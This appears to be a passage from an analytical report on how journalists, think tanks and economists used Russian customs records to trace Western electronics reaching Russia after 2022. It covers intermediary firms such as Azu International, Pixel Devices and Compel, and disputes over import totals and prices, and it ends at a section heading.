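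Reuters made a first attempt that August with RUSI and the Russian investigative site iStories. *New investigation finds shipment of Western computer parts used in Russian weapons* (Gauthier-Villars, Stecklow and colleagues, 2022) documented thousands of shipments of Western parts that had reached Russia since the invasion, mostly from sellers the manufacturers had not authorised. More than 15,000 shipments had arrived by the end of May, and over 7,700 of them contained Analog Devices products.

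Reuters bought the records from three vendors, which it did not name, and only one of them had data for 2022. To check that vendor, the reporters compared a sample of its older rows with the other two vendors' versions, and the dates, buyers, sellers and product codes matched. The match suggests that the vendor handled its data reliably. But the check could not cover the 2022 rows, and the three vendors may agree because they all bought from the same source.

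### The December investigation

Reuters and RUSI published a much fuller investigation on 13 December 2022, and the Cyprus Mail carried the text. It covers Russian imports from 1 April to 31 October. The reporters left out the first five weeks of the war, from 25 February to 31 March, because goods arriving then might have been shipped before the invasion or before the manufacturers announced they were suspending sales. In August, Texas Instruments had said that 36 of its own shipments, and six from an authorised distributor, were already on their way when the war began. Intel had said that some deliveries recorded in March were going to its own Russian offices, which it kept running until 5 April.

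Five weeks is enough time for air freight, but orders could still have been delayed. Elmec Trade, an Estonian wholesaler, sent at least $17 million of goods, including Analog Devices chips, directly from the EU to Russia during the seven months. Its manager said most of the Western chips had been ordered the previous year and delayed by the pandemic. Customs records could neither confirm nor refute this because they show when goods crossed the border, not when they were ordered.

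At least $2.6 billion of computer and other electronic components, by declared value, entered Russia in the seven months. At least $777 million of this came from five manufacturers whose chips had been found in Russian weapons: Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Germany's Infineon. Intel products made up at least $457 million, or 59% of the five-company total. Declared value is a poor guide to military importance because Intel's best-known products, processors for ordinary computers, cost far more than a typical missile part, which costs a few dollars.

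The headline of The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (2022) overstates the evidence. Reuters had reported that many of the mass-produced chips in Russian weapons were not under export restrictions, and a Hong Kong trader that ignores an American manufacturer's suspension of sales is not necessarily breaking a law. Some of the $2.6 billion in trade was probably illegal, but the records can't show how much.

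### Azu International

Customs records show that Azu International, an Istanbul company, shipped at least $20 million of components in seven months, including American chips. The main consignee was a Russian company called Fastimpeks, which received more than 900 shipments worth over $18 million in six months, according to *Intermediary Suppliers of Western Electronics to Russia Adapt*, a brief by Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research. Earlier records show that Fastimpeks had bought American products from Smart Impex, a German wholesaler, before the invasion. Kharon adds that those goods travelled through an intermediary in Turkey and that the shipments stopped only a few days before the war.

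Company registers linked the two sellers. Azu first appeared in the Turkish register in March 2022, a week before it began shipping to Russia. One of its two founders was Gokturk Agvaz, who also managed Smart Impex. The registers and customs records together, though neither alone, suggest that a businessman moved an existing customer from his German company to a Turkish one once EU rules had closed the German route.

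The Russian records do not cover the leg from Germany to Turkey, but Agvaz told Reuters in an October interview that Smart Impex could not sell to Russia, "and that's why we just sell to Turkey". He called Azu's sales to Russia a business secret, and later said that Smart Impex had not circumvented sanctions. On 30 November he sold his half of Azu to his co-founder.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Russian Financial Facilitators and Sanctions Evaders Around the World* (2023) announced sanctions on Azu in April 2023, mentioning its founding date and chip shipments. Britain followed in August, as FDD's *UK Sanctions Turkish Entities Supplying Electronics to Russia* (2023) reports. Kharon found that Fastimpeks already had a second route through another Turkish company, Cozum, which also bought components from Smart Impex and sent Fastimpeks 15 shipments worth about $210,000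 between September and November 2022. German authorities searched Smart Impex's offices in February 2023.

### Pixel Devices and KompLiga

The records list Pixel Devices, a Hong Kong company, as the shipper of at least $210 million of electronics to Russia from 1 April, including at least $50 million of Intel and AMD products. Its main customer, KompLiga in St Petersburg, imported at least $181 million in the same period, almost all of it from Pixel Devices. KompLiga could account for up to about 86% of Pixel Devices' sales to Russia. Anyone with the data can find such a pair from the shipper and consignee fields alone, by adding up each importer's purchases from each supplier and picking out the importers that depend on a single supplier.

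The trade records don't show who owned or ran Pixel Devices. Company filings in Hong Kong and Singapore show that it has a Singapore parent, which belongs to a Seychelles company. A firm controlled by Kirill Nosov, a Hong Kong resident with a Russian passport, set up Pixel Devices in 2017. Nosov said he had helped to establish it but did not work for it. Its only director, a Spaniard who runs an aviation club in Catalonia, told Reuters, "I'm not sure what goods are moving". A reporter who visited the Hong Kong office found a small room with boxes stacked to the ceiling and no staff.

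None of this proves that the company was a front. Pixel Devices answered that its employees mostly worked remotely or in warehouses, that it had supplied Russia for several years, and that it might have shipped Intel and AMD goods under long-term contracts. It could not confirm the values in the customs records and offered none of its own. The company predates the war, which supports part of this account. Two firms may also trade almost exclusively with each other for an innocent reason, such as a sole dealership. But Intel and AMD both said that Pixel Devices was not an authorised distributor, so they had not approved any such arrangement. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, now lists the company under its Russia programme in *Sanctions List Search*.

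### Titan-Micro and GK Radiant

GK Radiant, a Moscow distributor, had imported Western chips for years before the United States put it on the Entity List in July 2021, alleging that it bought American components likely meant for Russian military programmes. The customs records show its imports falling steeply afterwards. In November 2021 another Moscow importer, Titan-Micro, began buying parts made by Analog Devices and others. It imported at least $12.7 million of goods, $9.9 million of it after the start of April 2022. Some of its suppliers had also supplied GK Radiant, including Sinno Electronics, a Chinese company that the United States added to the Entity List in June 2022.

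Reuters visited Titan-Micro's registered address and found a wooden house in a birch forest in northern Moscow, with no sign of any business. The general manager hung up on the reporters, but an employee later told them that the staff worked on the 11th floor of 65 Profsoyuznaya Street, where GK Radiant also has its head office. Software that matches companies by registered address would not have linked the two.

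Titan-Micro's first imports came four months after the restrictions on GK Radiant, which fits the idea of a replacement much better than its registration date does. It started importing nine months after it was registered, so it was registered in about February 2021, some five months before the restrictions. Either someone prepared early or the company originally had another purpose. Reuters did not report a common owner, so the case rests on the shared suppliers, the timing and the office floor. That is fairly strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not show that the same people ran both companies.

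Sinno was listed in June 2022. In October 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the mainland Chinese and Hong Kong network that ran it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

### Signs of a replacement

These cases suggest four signs that a company has replaced one that can no longer trade: a recent registration, an almost exclusive trading partner, suppliers inherited from a restricted firm, and a shared address. Customs records are enough to find the exclusive partners and inherited suppliers. To find inherited suppliers, a researcher lists every company that sold to a restricted importer, then looks for consignees that started buying from several of them after the restriction took effect. The date a company first appears in the data is a rough substitute for its registration date, but identifying its owners requires a company register, and finding its real office may require a phone call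 or a visit.

Honest companies can show any of these signs. When many Western firms leave a market at once, new traders arrive to profit from the gap. Few foreign suppliers are willing to sell to Russia, so two unrelated importers of the same brand may well share suppliers. Unrelated companies can also share an address, since a business centre has many tenants. Size can help to separate ordinary newcomers from replacements, because new companies seldom grow very fast without someone else's customers, money or contacts. For example, Fortap, an importer that a Russian businessman set up in St Petersburg in April 2022, had bought at least $138 million of electronics by the time Reuters published. One of its biggest suppliers was Bion Group, a Turkish former textile trader.

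The U.S. Department of the Treasury reasoned in much the same way in June 2024. It said that after it sanctioned the Ostec Group, a Russian military contractor, in May 2022, Ostec's suppliers began shipping to Fabcenter, which builds clean rooms for the electronics industry. Fabcenter shares a location with Ostec, and its owner had worked for Ostec for more than a decade. Three of the exporters, in Kazakhstan, Turkey and Hong Kong, were established between May and August 2022.

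Some intermediaries operated openly. Novelco, a Moscow logistics firm, held a seminar for its clients in September 2022 on alternative ways to deliver goods to Russia. In March, its chief executive had registered a company in Istanbul, Smart Trading, which then shipped at least $660,000 of American chipmakers' products. A logistics firm's own trading company may thus appear in the shipper field, contrary to the usual assumption that forwarders only move other people's goods.

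The method's main weakness is that it works only after the goods have moved. Azu had been shipping to Russia for about a year when the Treasury sanctioned it.

### Whether Russia's chip supply fell by 70%

When Reuters asked the US Commerce Department about its findings, a spokesperson said Russia's access to semiconductors "from all sources" had fallen by nearly 70%. In the customs records, however, the declared value of Russia's semiconductor imports had risen sharply since the invasion. The department said it had analysed different data and could not comment on Reuters' findings.

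Earlier official figures had been even higher. In June 2022 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said global chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90%, Euronews (2022) reported. In October a joint alert from three departments gave a figure of 70%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Sanctions Continuing to Slash Russia Chip Imports* (2022). In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, delivered to allied officials at about the same time, Graves compared Russia's imports with the same period of 2021 and cited only "public reporting" for the effects he described. He repeated the figure in early 2023, after Reuters published its contrary finding.

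None of these statements explained the calculation, but other official evidence at the time came from exporting countries. In mid-2022, Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the Senate that American exports of newly controlled goods to Russia had fallen 95.9%, and he cited a study of what 54 countries were selling there. Exporting countries' data was the obvious source because Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade statistics.

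Two later studies help explain the disagreement. *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (David, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), from the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, added up the chip exports to Russia that 57 economies reported. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compared exporters' figures with Russian customs records for the four codes that cover processors, memory chips, amplifiers and other integrated circuits.

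| What the study measured | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all chip exports reported by Russia's partners (David and colleagues) | monthly median for January 2019 to February 2022 | China and Hong Kong alone at 55% of that median in November 2022 |
| Value of exports reported by partners, four codes (Kossek and Stewart) | about $80–100 million a month | a third to a half of earlier levels |
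| Value in Russian customs records, same codes | about $50–150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021 | almost $300 million in December 2022 |
| Net weight in Russian customs records, same codes | earlier trend | slightly below the trend |

Exporters' figures show a large fall and importers' figures a large rise, even for the same product codes, partly because the people filling in the forms have different incentives. An exporter that declares Russia as the destination risks sanctions, so it has a reason to name another country or to sell through one, but a Moscow importer breaks no Russian law by declaring the same chips. Goods that only change planes in Istanbul may never enter Turkey's export statistics, and some countries do not publish usable figures. The Russian value may also include the mark-ups of several intermediaries.

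Graves's comparison with 2021 also makes the fall look larger than a comparison with a normal year would, because Russian chip imports were unusually high in late 2021, possibly due to stockpiling by companies. Their value in December 2021 was 57% higher than a year earlier. By David and colleagues' figures, exports from China and Hong Kong in November 2022 equalled 45% of Russia's 2019 imports but only 33% of its 2021 imports.

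Finally, Russia could have received fewer chips while their total value rose. If it received 70% fewer, the average price would have to more than triple to keep the total value level (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3). Kossek and Stewart did find higher prices, with total value up and weight slightly down, and they take this as a sign that the controls made procurement harder. But the fall in weight was far smaller than 70%, even allowing for weight being only a rough measure of the number of chips. Higher prices therefore explain little of the disagreement, and most of it seems to come from using exporters' reports instead of importers' declarations.

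On this evidence, Reuters had the better measure of what was reaching Russia. Its main weakness is that it relied on values reported by importers, and an importer who wants to move money out of Russia has a reason to overstate prices.

### The manufacturers' replies and the limits of the records

Reuters gave the five manufacturers the customs data on their products. AMD, Analog Devices and Infineon had opened internal investigations earlier, when Reuters showed them data for its August report. In December Intel said it was taking the findings "very seriously" and its distributors had to comply with export rules. AMD said it required its customers and authorised distributors to stop selling its products into Russia, and Infineon said it had told its distributors to prevent such deliveries. Texas Instruments said it had shipped nothing to Russia since the end of February. Analog Devices did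 not respond, though in August it had said any such shipment would violate its express instructions.

These replies are compatible with the customs records, which mostly name other companies as the shippers. But in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee judged that Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments had not done enough in response when outsiders traced their products to Russian weapons.

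Reuters acknowledged the records do not identify the exact type of chip. This made it harder for manufacturers to work out which distributor had sold a part, and readers could not tell a laptop processor from a model that RUSI had found in a missile. Reuters also said the records do not show what happens to the goods once they reach Russia. KompLiga, for example, supplies IT products to other businesses, so its purchases could have gone to an office or an arms factory.

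The August report had come closer to military users, finding that Altera and Xilinx chips went to Radiopriborsnab, an electronic components supplier in which the state defence company Rostec has an indirect stake. These chips were the same kind as those recovered from Russian radio and electronic-warfare equipment, but Reuters could not trace how any specific chip had got into a weapon.

Reporters could follow the supply chain further when they studied a single weapon. Working for Reuters and iStories, again with RUSI, Grey, Tamman and Zholobova investigated the Orlan-10, a cheap Russian drone that directs artillery fire. They followed its supplies through an office above a Hong Kong market and a house in suburban Florida to the production line at the Special Technology Centre in St Petersburg. Because they knew who made the drone, they could look for that maker's suppliers instead of guessing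 what a wholesaler's customers had done with the chips.

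## 2023 to early 2024: measuring Russia's whole trade in controlled electronics

In 2023 researchers began adding up every Russian import record for controlled electronics to measure how large the trade was and whether it was growing. Tracing one drone maker's suppliers can show how a part reached a factory, but not the size or growth of the whole trade. The main totals come from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), whose team published them through the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions. The group's members consult the Ukrainian government and want tighter controls, and the wording of the papers sometimes reflects this.

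KSE began with the parts found in Russian weapons. In *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues (2023) listed 1,057 foreign components from 58 captured pieces of Russian equipment, then looked for the same kinds of goods in Russian import data. Imports of these goods had fully recovered by the end of 2022, and semiconductor imports had risen above their pre-sanctions level. Imports of a subset of the goods then fell by 14% in the first quarter of 2023. The team could not tell whether Russia was struggling to get these parts or its importers were hiding more of their purchases, and the same uncertainty applies to later falls in the data.

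### Two lists of goods

Seven months later, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, measured the trade from January 2021 to October 2023 using two lists of goods. The first, "battlefield goods", is the common high priority list as of September 2023, when it had 45 six-digit HS codes. Governments publish this list, so anyone with the import data can repeat the count. But six-digit codes are broad, and some cover mostly civilian goods such as smartphones. KSE therefore compiled a second list, "critical components", with 485 ten-digit codes. It leaves out some of the civilian goods and adds products that KSE considers important to the arms industry. The last four digits of these codes are specific to Russia, so the list cannot be applied directly to other countries' records.

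Both lists include goods other than electronics. Russia imported $8.77 billion of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, including $2.76 billion of communications equipment and $2.06 billion of semiconductors, which made up less than a quarter of the total. Imports of critical components came to $22.23 billion, and the largest category was car parts, at $5.63 billion. Semiconductors accounted for only $2.21 billion, so quoting the $22.23 billion total as the value of Russia's chip imports overstates them tenfold.

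### One consignment, four countries

KSE sorted each transaction by four countries: where the producer has its headquarters, where the factory is, where the final seller is, and where the goods left for Russia. The hypothetical microcontrollers from Istanbul would count as American by producer, Malaysian by manufacture, Hong Kong by seller and Turkish by dispatch. KSE had to assign each producer's home country itself and had not finished, so 8% of the battlefield goods and 20.5% of the critical components had no producer country.

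The table gives shares of import value for January to October 2023. "Coalition" means the countries that had imposed export controls on Russia, including the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| | Battlefield goods: coalition | Battlefield goods: mainland China | Critical components: coalition | Critical components: mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 41.2% |
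| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | 27.2% | 58.7% |
| Final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 13.8% | 38.9% |
| Place of dispatch | 4.8% | 53.2% | 12.9% | 53.8% |

(The paper's text puts coalition sellers of critical components at 11.8%, but the parts in its chart add up to 13.8%.)

The claim that almost half of the trade came from coalition producers rests on their 43.9% share of battlefield goods. If every unassigned producer were from a coalition country, the share would be about 52%. For critical components, the known share is about a third. Bilousova and colleagues also give 48.5%, which is easy to confuse with the producers' share. That figure covers battlefield goods for which a coalition country played any of the four roles, so it includes a Chinese-branded router sold by a Swiss company.

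The coalition's share of battlefield goods falls at every step towards Russia. Western customs officers could have stopped the 4.8% that left from coalition territory, worth about $420 million, but most of the rest never passed through Western customs. Factories outside the coalition made about $2 billion of the goods for coalition companies, and roughly two-thirds of that came from factories in China. KSE concludes that effective control has to begin with the manufacturer's first sale to a distributor, because the goods become harder to trace with every later sale.

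The seller's location and the place of dispatch can also differ. Hong Kong companies sold 30.9% of the battlefield goods, but only 22.7% left from Hong Kong, while far more left mainland China than mainland companies sold. Some Hong Kong traders were evidently selling goods that went straight from the mainland to Russia. An investigator who searched only for shipments from Hong Kong would miss those sales.

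### The $932 million average

Bilousova and colleagues put average imports of battlefield goods in January to October 2023 at $932 million a month, 10% below the level before the sanctions. But $8.77 billion over ten months is only $877 million a month. The paper does not explain the difference, but its own figures do:

| Period | Battlefield goods, monthly average | Critical components, monthly average |
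|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $565 million | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023, calculated from the totals | $877 million | $2.22 billion |
| August 2022 to October 2023, calculated | about $932 million | about $2.29 billion |

The $932 million is the average for the 15 months after the initial collapse, which a chart in the paper labels the "rebound phase". Adding five months at $1.04 billion each to the $8.77 billion for the other ten months, then dividing by 15, gives $931 million, and rounding explains the $1 million difference. The same calculation reproduces the paper's $2.29 billion for critical components. The text evidently gives the chart's averages for the wrong period.

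With the right averages, imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were about 15% below the earlier level, and critical components about 31% below instead of 28.8%. The trade had returned to normal in late 2022 and then fallen by about 15%. Reading $932 million as a figure for 2023 hides that fall and makes the trade look as if it had almost returned to normal. KSE also reports that the 2023 total was 20.5% higher than in the same months of 2022, which is compatible with the fall because those months of 2022 include the collapse.

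The choice of pre-war baseline matters at least as much. Russian importers bought $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month in the last quarter of 2021, which KSE attributes to preparations for the war. Without that quarter, the pre-war monthly average drops to about $890 million, and imports in 2023 were only about 1% lower. Imports of critical components were still about 24% lower. So it is fair to say that Russia's recorded spending on battlefield goods in 2023 was close to its normal pre-war level, although KSE's 10% figure is not the right evidence for this.

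### How complete the records are

Two groups of economists have since used Russian import transactions to study the sanctions, and their checks help in judging KSE's totals. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, compared their customs totals with Russia's official statistics. The two matched almost exactly until Russia stopped publishing its statistics shortly before the invasion. After that, the customs data continued to closely follow the exports reported by Russia's trading partners, apart from a steady gap that probably reflects freight and insurance costs.

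A vendor that had lost or duplicated a large share of the rows would have failed this test, but the test is less reliable for narrow categories. Chips are a small part of Russia's imports, so a few duplicated consignments could inflate one brand's total without noticeably changing the national figure.

Egorov and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on wartime customs records. They used earlier records to identify Russian companies that had imported goods that were later sanctioned. Financial statements show that these companies then lost about 13% of their revenue compared with similar companies. If large unrecorded imports had replaced the missing goods, their sales should have held up better. This evidence is useful for machinery and industrial inputs, but less so for chips, which smugglers could bring in in small quantities without affecting any company's annual accounts.

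The records cover little of Russia's trade with its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs-free bloc that includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. KSE found that sellers in these countries supplied only 2% of battlefield goods, and warned that this figure is probably too low. Russian import data capture even less of another route, in which exporters send goods across Russia to a neighbouring country but the goods never arrive. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) found in *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* that such goods accounted for around half of the unexplained increase in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and other neighbours. The exporter's declaration names the neighbouring country, such as Kazakhstan, and if nobody clears the goods as Russian imports, they will be missing from KSE's totals.

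The records also give little detail about geography inside Russia. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates port activity from satellite images, notes that none of the customs and transaction records in the sanctions literature includes the name of a Russian port. Analysts can usually identify the buyer from these records, but not the port where the goods arrived.

### Value, price and volume

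KSE's totals are in dollars, so they rise when Russia buys more chips or pays more for each one. Bilousova and colleagues had unit counts for most Analog Devices and Texas Instruments transactions, so they could separate the two effects. Average prices had risen by a factor of 2.2 for Analog Devices products and 2.6 for Texas Instruments products. The monthly value of Analog Devices imports in 2023 was 2.6 times its 2021 level (162% higher). If the price comparison also starts from 2021, dividing 2.6 by 2.2 gives about 1.2 times as many chips. Russia imported fewer Texas Instruments chips, even though their total value rose.

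KSE offers several explanations for the higher average prices. A chip may pass through as many as five intermediaries, each adding a margin, in which case sanctions are raising Russia's costs. Importers may also have switched to more advanced chips for military customers, in which case the average rose because Russia was getting better parts. General market prices went up too. Averages by brand cannot separate these explanations, but comparing the price of the same part number before and after the invasion would.

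Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, studied prices across all Russian imports from outside the Eurasian Economic Union. They had a unit count in only 42.6% of cases but a weight in more than 99%, so they calculated prices per unit where they could and per kilogram elsewhere. They found that prices of Western-branded goods rose 20–25% more than prices of goods with brands from neutral countries in the same product code and month. This is much less than the doubling KSE found, but it measures only the increase beyond that of similar goods, and the sample includes everything from cars to pumps.

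Egorov and colleagues, by contrast, found no extra rise in the price per kilogram of sanctioned products as a whole. These findings can all be true, because if importers pay double for an American chip and replace other American chips with cheaper Chinese ones, the average price for the category may hardly move. Egorov and colleagues also estimated similar falls in trade by weight and by value, so higher prices did not conceal a much larger fall in tonnage, although tonnage is a crude measure for chips.

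RUSI's Byrne (2024) told a US Senate committee that in many cases Russia's imports of microelectronics had increased drastically after the invasion. Imports of Analog Devices chips did increase drastically in dollars, but the number of chips rose only modestly, and the number of Texas Instruments chips did not rise. Unit counts are better evidence about Russian arms production, because a missile needs a certain number of chips whatever their price. Dollar totals are more useful for judging how much Russia was willing to pay.

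### What Russia would have imported without the sanctions

A comparison with 2021 also doesn't account for the war's effect on demand. Russian arms factories were working around the clock in 2023 and would have needed more chips, so level imports could still mean a shortage. Egorov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of sanctions by comparing sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones in the same broad category, before and after the invasion. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap that opened between them is the effect of the sanctions.

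Direct imports of sanctioned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. Trade through other countries replaced about half of the loss, and total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023. But the team found no significant fall for a short list of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. If anything, their value rose. The method may work badly for this list, because military demand for these parts probably grew more than demand for comparable products. Still, Russia seems to have protected its most important purchases while civilian industry bore more of the shortage.

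The economists disagree about how Russia replaced the missing goods. Chupilkin and colleagues sorted imports by brand. Between March–December 2021 and the same months of 2023, direct imports of Western-branded dual-use goods (a much wider category than electronics) fell by $46.9 billion. Traders in neutral countries replaced about 20% of that loss with goods of the same Western brands, and non-Western brands replaced another 23%. Egorov and colleagues sorted imports by place of manufacture and found that friendly countries were almost entirely re-exporting goods made elsewhere, with Russia switching little to those countries' own products.

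The disagreement may come from weighting. Chupilkin and colleagues added up dollars, whereas the regressions by Egorov and colleagues give a small trade flow as much influence as a large one. The choice of field does not explain the disagreement, because it should have led Egorov and colleagues to find more switching. An American-branded chip made in China and sold from China is a rerouted Western product by brand but a Chinese one by place of manufacture. For semiconductors alone, Egorov and colleagues did find that a meaningful share came from the country where they were made.

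### What a brand name shows

The brand field makes Russian records far more useful than American bills of lading, but it is also the easiest field to misread. The largest producers of battlefield goods in KSE's data for January to October 2023 were Intel ($351 million), China's Huawei ($286 million), Analog Devices ($269 million), AMD ($174 million) and Texas Instruments ($140 million). Bilousova and colleagues write that most major coalition technology companies "continue to trade with Russia through third-country intermediaries", and that many have increased their supplies, "knowingly or not". The records show only that goods bearing these companies' names continued to arrive, whoever sold them. KSE acknowledges in a footnote that its findings do not necessarily represent violations, because the controls have many exemptions.

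Kossek and Stewart report that most American manufacturers have said they comply with export controls, have halted sales to Russia and have tried to improve their checks on customers. Nothing in the declarations contradicts this. KSE's best argument against the companies is that their results differ. Monthly imports of Intel products fell from $64 million in 2022 to $39 million in 2023, while those of Analog Devices products rose by 51% to $27 million, and KSE concludes that compliance efforts at Analog Devices were "clearly insufficient". But the two companies sell different products, and Russian demand for office computers and for the signal-processing chips in weapons could easily have moved in opposite directions, whatever either company did.

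Chupilkin and colleagues have some indirect evidence about what manufacturers knew, based on grouping Western brands by what their owners had announced about Russia. The extra price increase was 34% for brands whose owners had withdrawn and 6% for those whose owners were buying time, and they suggest that owners may have had some knowledge of the indirect trade. A simpler explanation is that a company that really cuts off its Russian distributors makes its products scarcer, which raises prices even if the company has no idea how the products reach Russia.

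Brand totals also depend on importers filling in the brand field. Kossek and Stewart calculated the combined share of Intel, Analog Devices, AMD and Texas Instruments in Russia's imports of the four top-tier chip codes. It was 73.5% in 2020, 53.6% in 2021, 60.6% in 2022 and 40.5% in 2023. The fall in 2023 may not show that the controls worked, because more declarations that year had no brand. If, for example, every row in 2022 named a brand and a third of the 2023 value did not, the four companies' share of branded goods in 2023 would be 40.5 ÷ 0.67, or about 60%, the same as in 2022. The share had also dropped by 20 points between 2020 and 2021, before the wartime controls, so a change of this size can have other causes. Chinese chips, the obvious replacement, still made up less than 10% of the total.

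The same problem affects one of KSE's more hopeful findings. KSE tracked imports of critical components from more than 250 companies whose products had turned up in Russian weapons. These imports fell to $242 million a month in July–October 2023, 40% below the second half of 2022. But if an importer leaves the brand blank, a chip may drop out of this sample even though it still reaches Russia. Importers had good reason to do this, because journalists had by then been publishing findings from these records for about a year.

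Blank fields were common long before that. Chupilkin and colleagues found no usable trademark for about 35% of all Russian imports by value, often because the goods, such as farm produce, had none. They saw no increase in 2022, so if chip importers began hiding brands, they probably did so later or only for sensitive goods. The field also needs cleaning, since 61 of its 1,000 most important spellings were versions of "not applicable" and another 40 were variants of known brands, such as "BMW AG" for BMW.

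Counterfeits and old stock distort the figures in other ways. A customs declaration repeats what the importer wrote, so a fake Texas Instruments chip counts towards Texas Instruments' total. A genuine chip may have spent years in a Hong Kong warehouse, so its import date doesn't show when the maker sold it. In their June 2023 report, Bilousova and colleagues cite an estimate that Russian arms makers held enough components for about three years of production. A factory drawing on such stocks can build missiles in a year when it imports few parts, and its imports can later rise merely because it is restocking.

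### The Chinese suppliers

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* examines the Chinese suppliers that had taken over much of the trade. The institute, a Washington research group known for its work on nuclear weapons, reviewed more than 295,000 records of Chinese companies' exports to Russia from May 2022 to December 2023. The records covered the same four top-tier chip codes and totaled about $1.5 billion, or roughly $5,000 per record. Imports peaked at $125 million in late 2023.

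The total is small compared with Kossek and Stewart's figures, which put Russia's imports of these chips at about $200 million or more a month for much of the period, mostly from Hong Kong and China. Twenty months at that rate would be around $4 billion. The institute's figure therefore fits a total for mainland suppliers better than one that includes Hong Kong.

The institute describes the shipments as Western electronics sent by obscure Chinese firms. The brands in its data include Texas Instruments, Xilinx, Analog Devices, Intel and Nvidia. The Nvidia goods include Jetson Orin modules, small computers for running AI on robots and drones. According to the institute, Russia's Lancet attack drone uses Jetson modules to identify and track targets. But the 17 leading Western brands account for nearly $476 million, less than a third of the total. The rest could be smaller Western brands, Chinese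 chips or goods with no declared brand. Given Kossek and Stewart's finding about Chinese chips, much of the rest is probably Western, but the brand field alone does not show that.

The institute wants the US government to fine chip companies whose goods reach Russia, even inadvertently, and considers the chips in downed drones and missiles more than sufficient evidence. That position goes well beyond what the wreckage or the import records can prove about a manufacturer. A case against a particular company would need that company's sales records, showing which distributor bought the parts and what warnings the company had received.

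Even a supplier's recorded location can depend on which vendor provided the data. In some versions of the Russian data, imports from Hong Kong drop sharply from March 2023 and are replaced by imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States. When Kossek and Stewart looked at the sellers' locations instead, they found that Hong Kong companies were still supplying almost all of these goods. A researcher with only one of those versions could have wrongly reported that Hong Kong had cracked down on the trade. Most of the places that replaced Hong Kong make or package chips, so some vendors may have entered the country of manufacture as the country of dispatch.

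### Compel and its German supplier

National totals do little to explain why a particular supplier kept going. In *In Plain Sight* (December 2023), Byrne worked with the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur and Germany's ARD Monitor to examine Compel, a large Moscow distributor. Boris Rudyak registered the company in 1993 and says he had earlier brought suitcases of chips home from Singapore. Compel imported an average of $32.2 million of microelectronics and related goods a year in 2019–2021. In the first seven months of 2023 it imported about $29 million, a pace of roughly $50 million a year, or 54% more. If the prices Compel paid had doubled, as they did for Analog Devices products generally, it was receiving fewer parts than before the war.

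Most of the goods came from two companies, WWSemicon in Munich and Finder Technology in Hong Kong. Byrne gives their combined share of Compel's imports as "at least 65%" since 2022 in one place and over 98% after the invasion in another, without reconciling the two figures. Before the war, 98% of WWSemicon's recorded exports went to Compel and another Rudyak company. That figure comes from Russian trade data, so it presumably covers only WWSemicon's exports to Russia, not all of its sales.

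Company registers supplied information missing from the customs records, as they had for the intermediaries that Reuters traced in 2022. Oleg Shtots had co-founded both suppliers in 2005. WWSemicon's owners now include several former Compel employees, one of them Rudyak's daughter. Unlike the new Turkish and Hong Kong traders of 2022, these companies had worked with Compel for nearly 20 years and continued to do so.

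Rudyak told Nieuwsuur that WWSemicon was not part of Compel's network, though the two had done "good business before the war". WWSemicon said it had stopped shipments to Compel "long ago", but the trade records show exports worth millions of dollars continuing as late as July 2023, the month the US Treasury sanctioned Compel. Finder Technology did not respond. In June and July 2023 it shipped Compel more than $1.1 million of goods under the nine codes the United States then considered most important to Russian weapons.

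Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, NXP, STMicroelectronics and three other manufacturers had ended sales to Russia, and many manufacturers had forbidden their distributors to sell there. Compel still imported thousands of shipments of the seven companies' components. The manufacturers may have kept their word, since a German wholesaler can buy chips openly in Europe. But a manufacturer or distributor could have learned from the German company register that a supplier was run by former employees of a Russian distributor.

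Russian arms makers seldom appear as importers in the customs data, so most studies cannot follow the chips past the first Russian buyer. Byrne's team used data on payments to Compel to look further. Between January 2022 and January 2023, several companies that Western governments later sanctioned as part of Russia's defence industry paid Compel thousands of times. They included Testkomplekt, a key supplier to Radiopriborsnab, the Rostec-linked company that Reuters had found importing Altera and Xilinx chips. The payments are much better evidence of military customers than Compel's imports alone. But Compel also sold to ordinary businesses, and a payment does not by itself show which parts the customer received or whether they came from Munich.

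## 2024 to 2026: official use of the Russian records, and their decline

In March 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began sending American companies the names of foreign suppliers that, according to commercial datasets, were diverting priority goods to Russia. Until then, journalists and researchers had done most of the public work with purchased customs records. The U.S. government now expected exporters to act on such records, although the Russian ones became much less complete after 2023.

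### Supplier lists and warning letters

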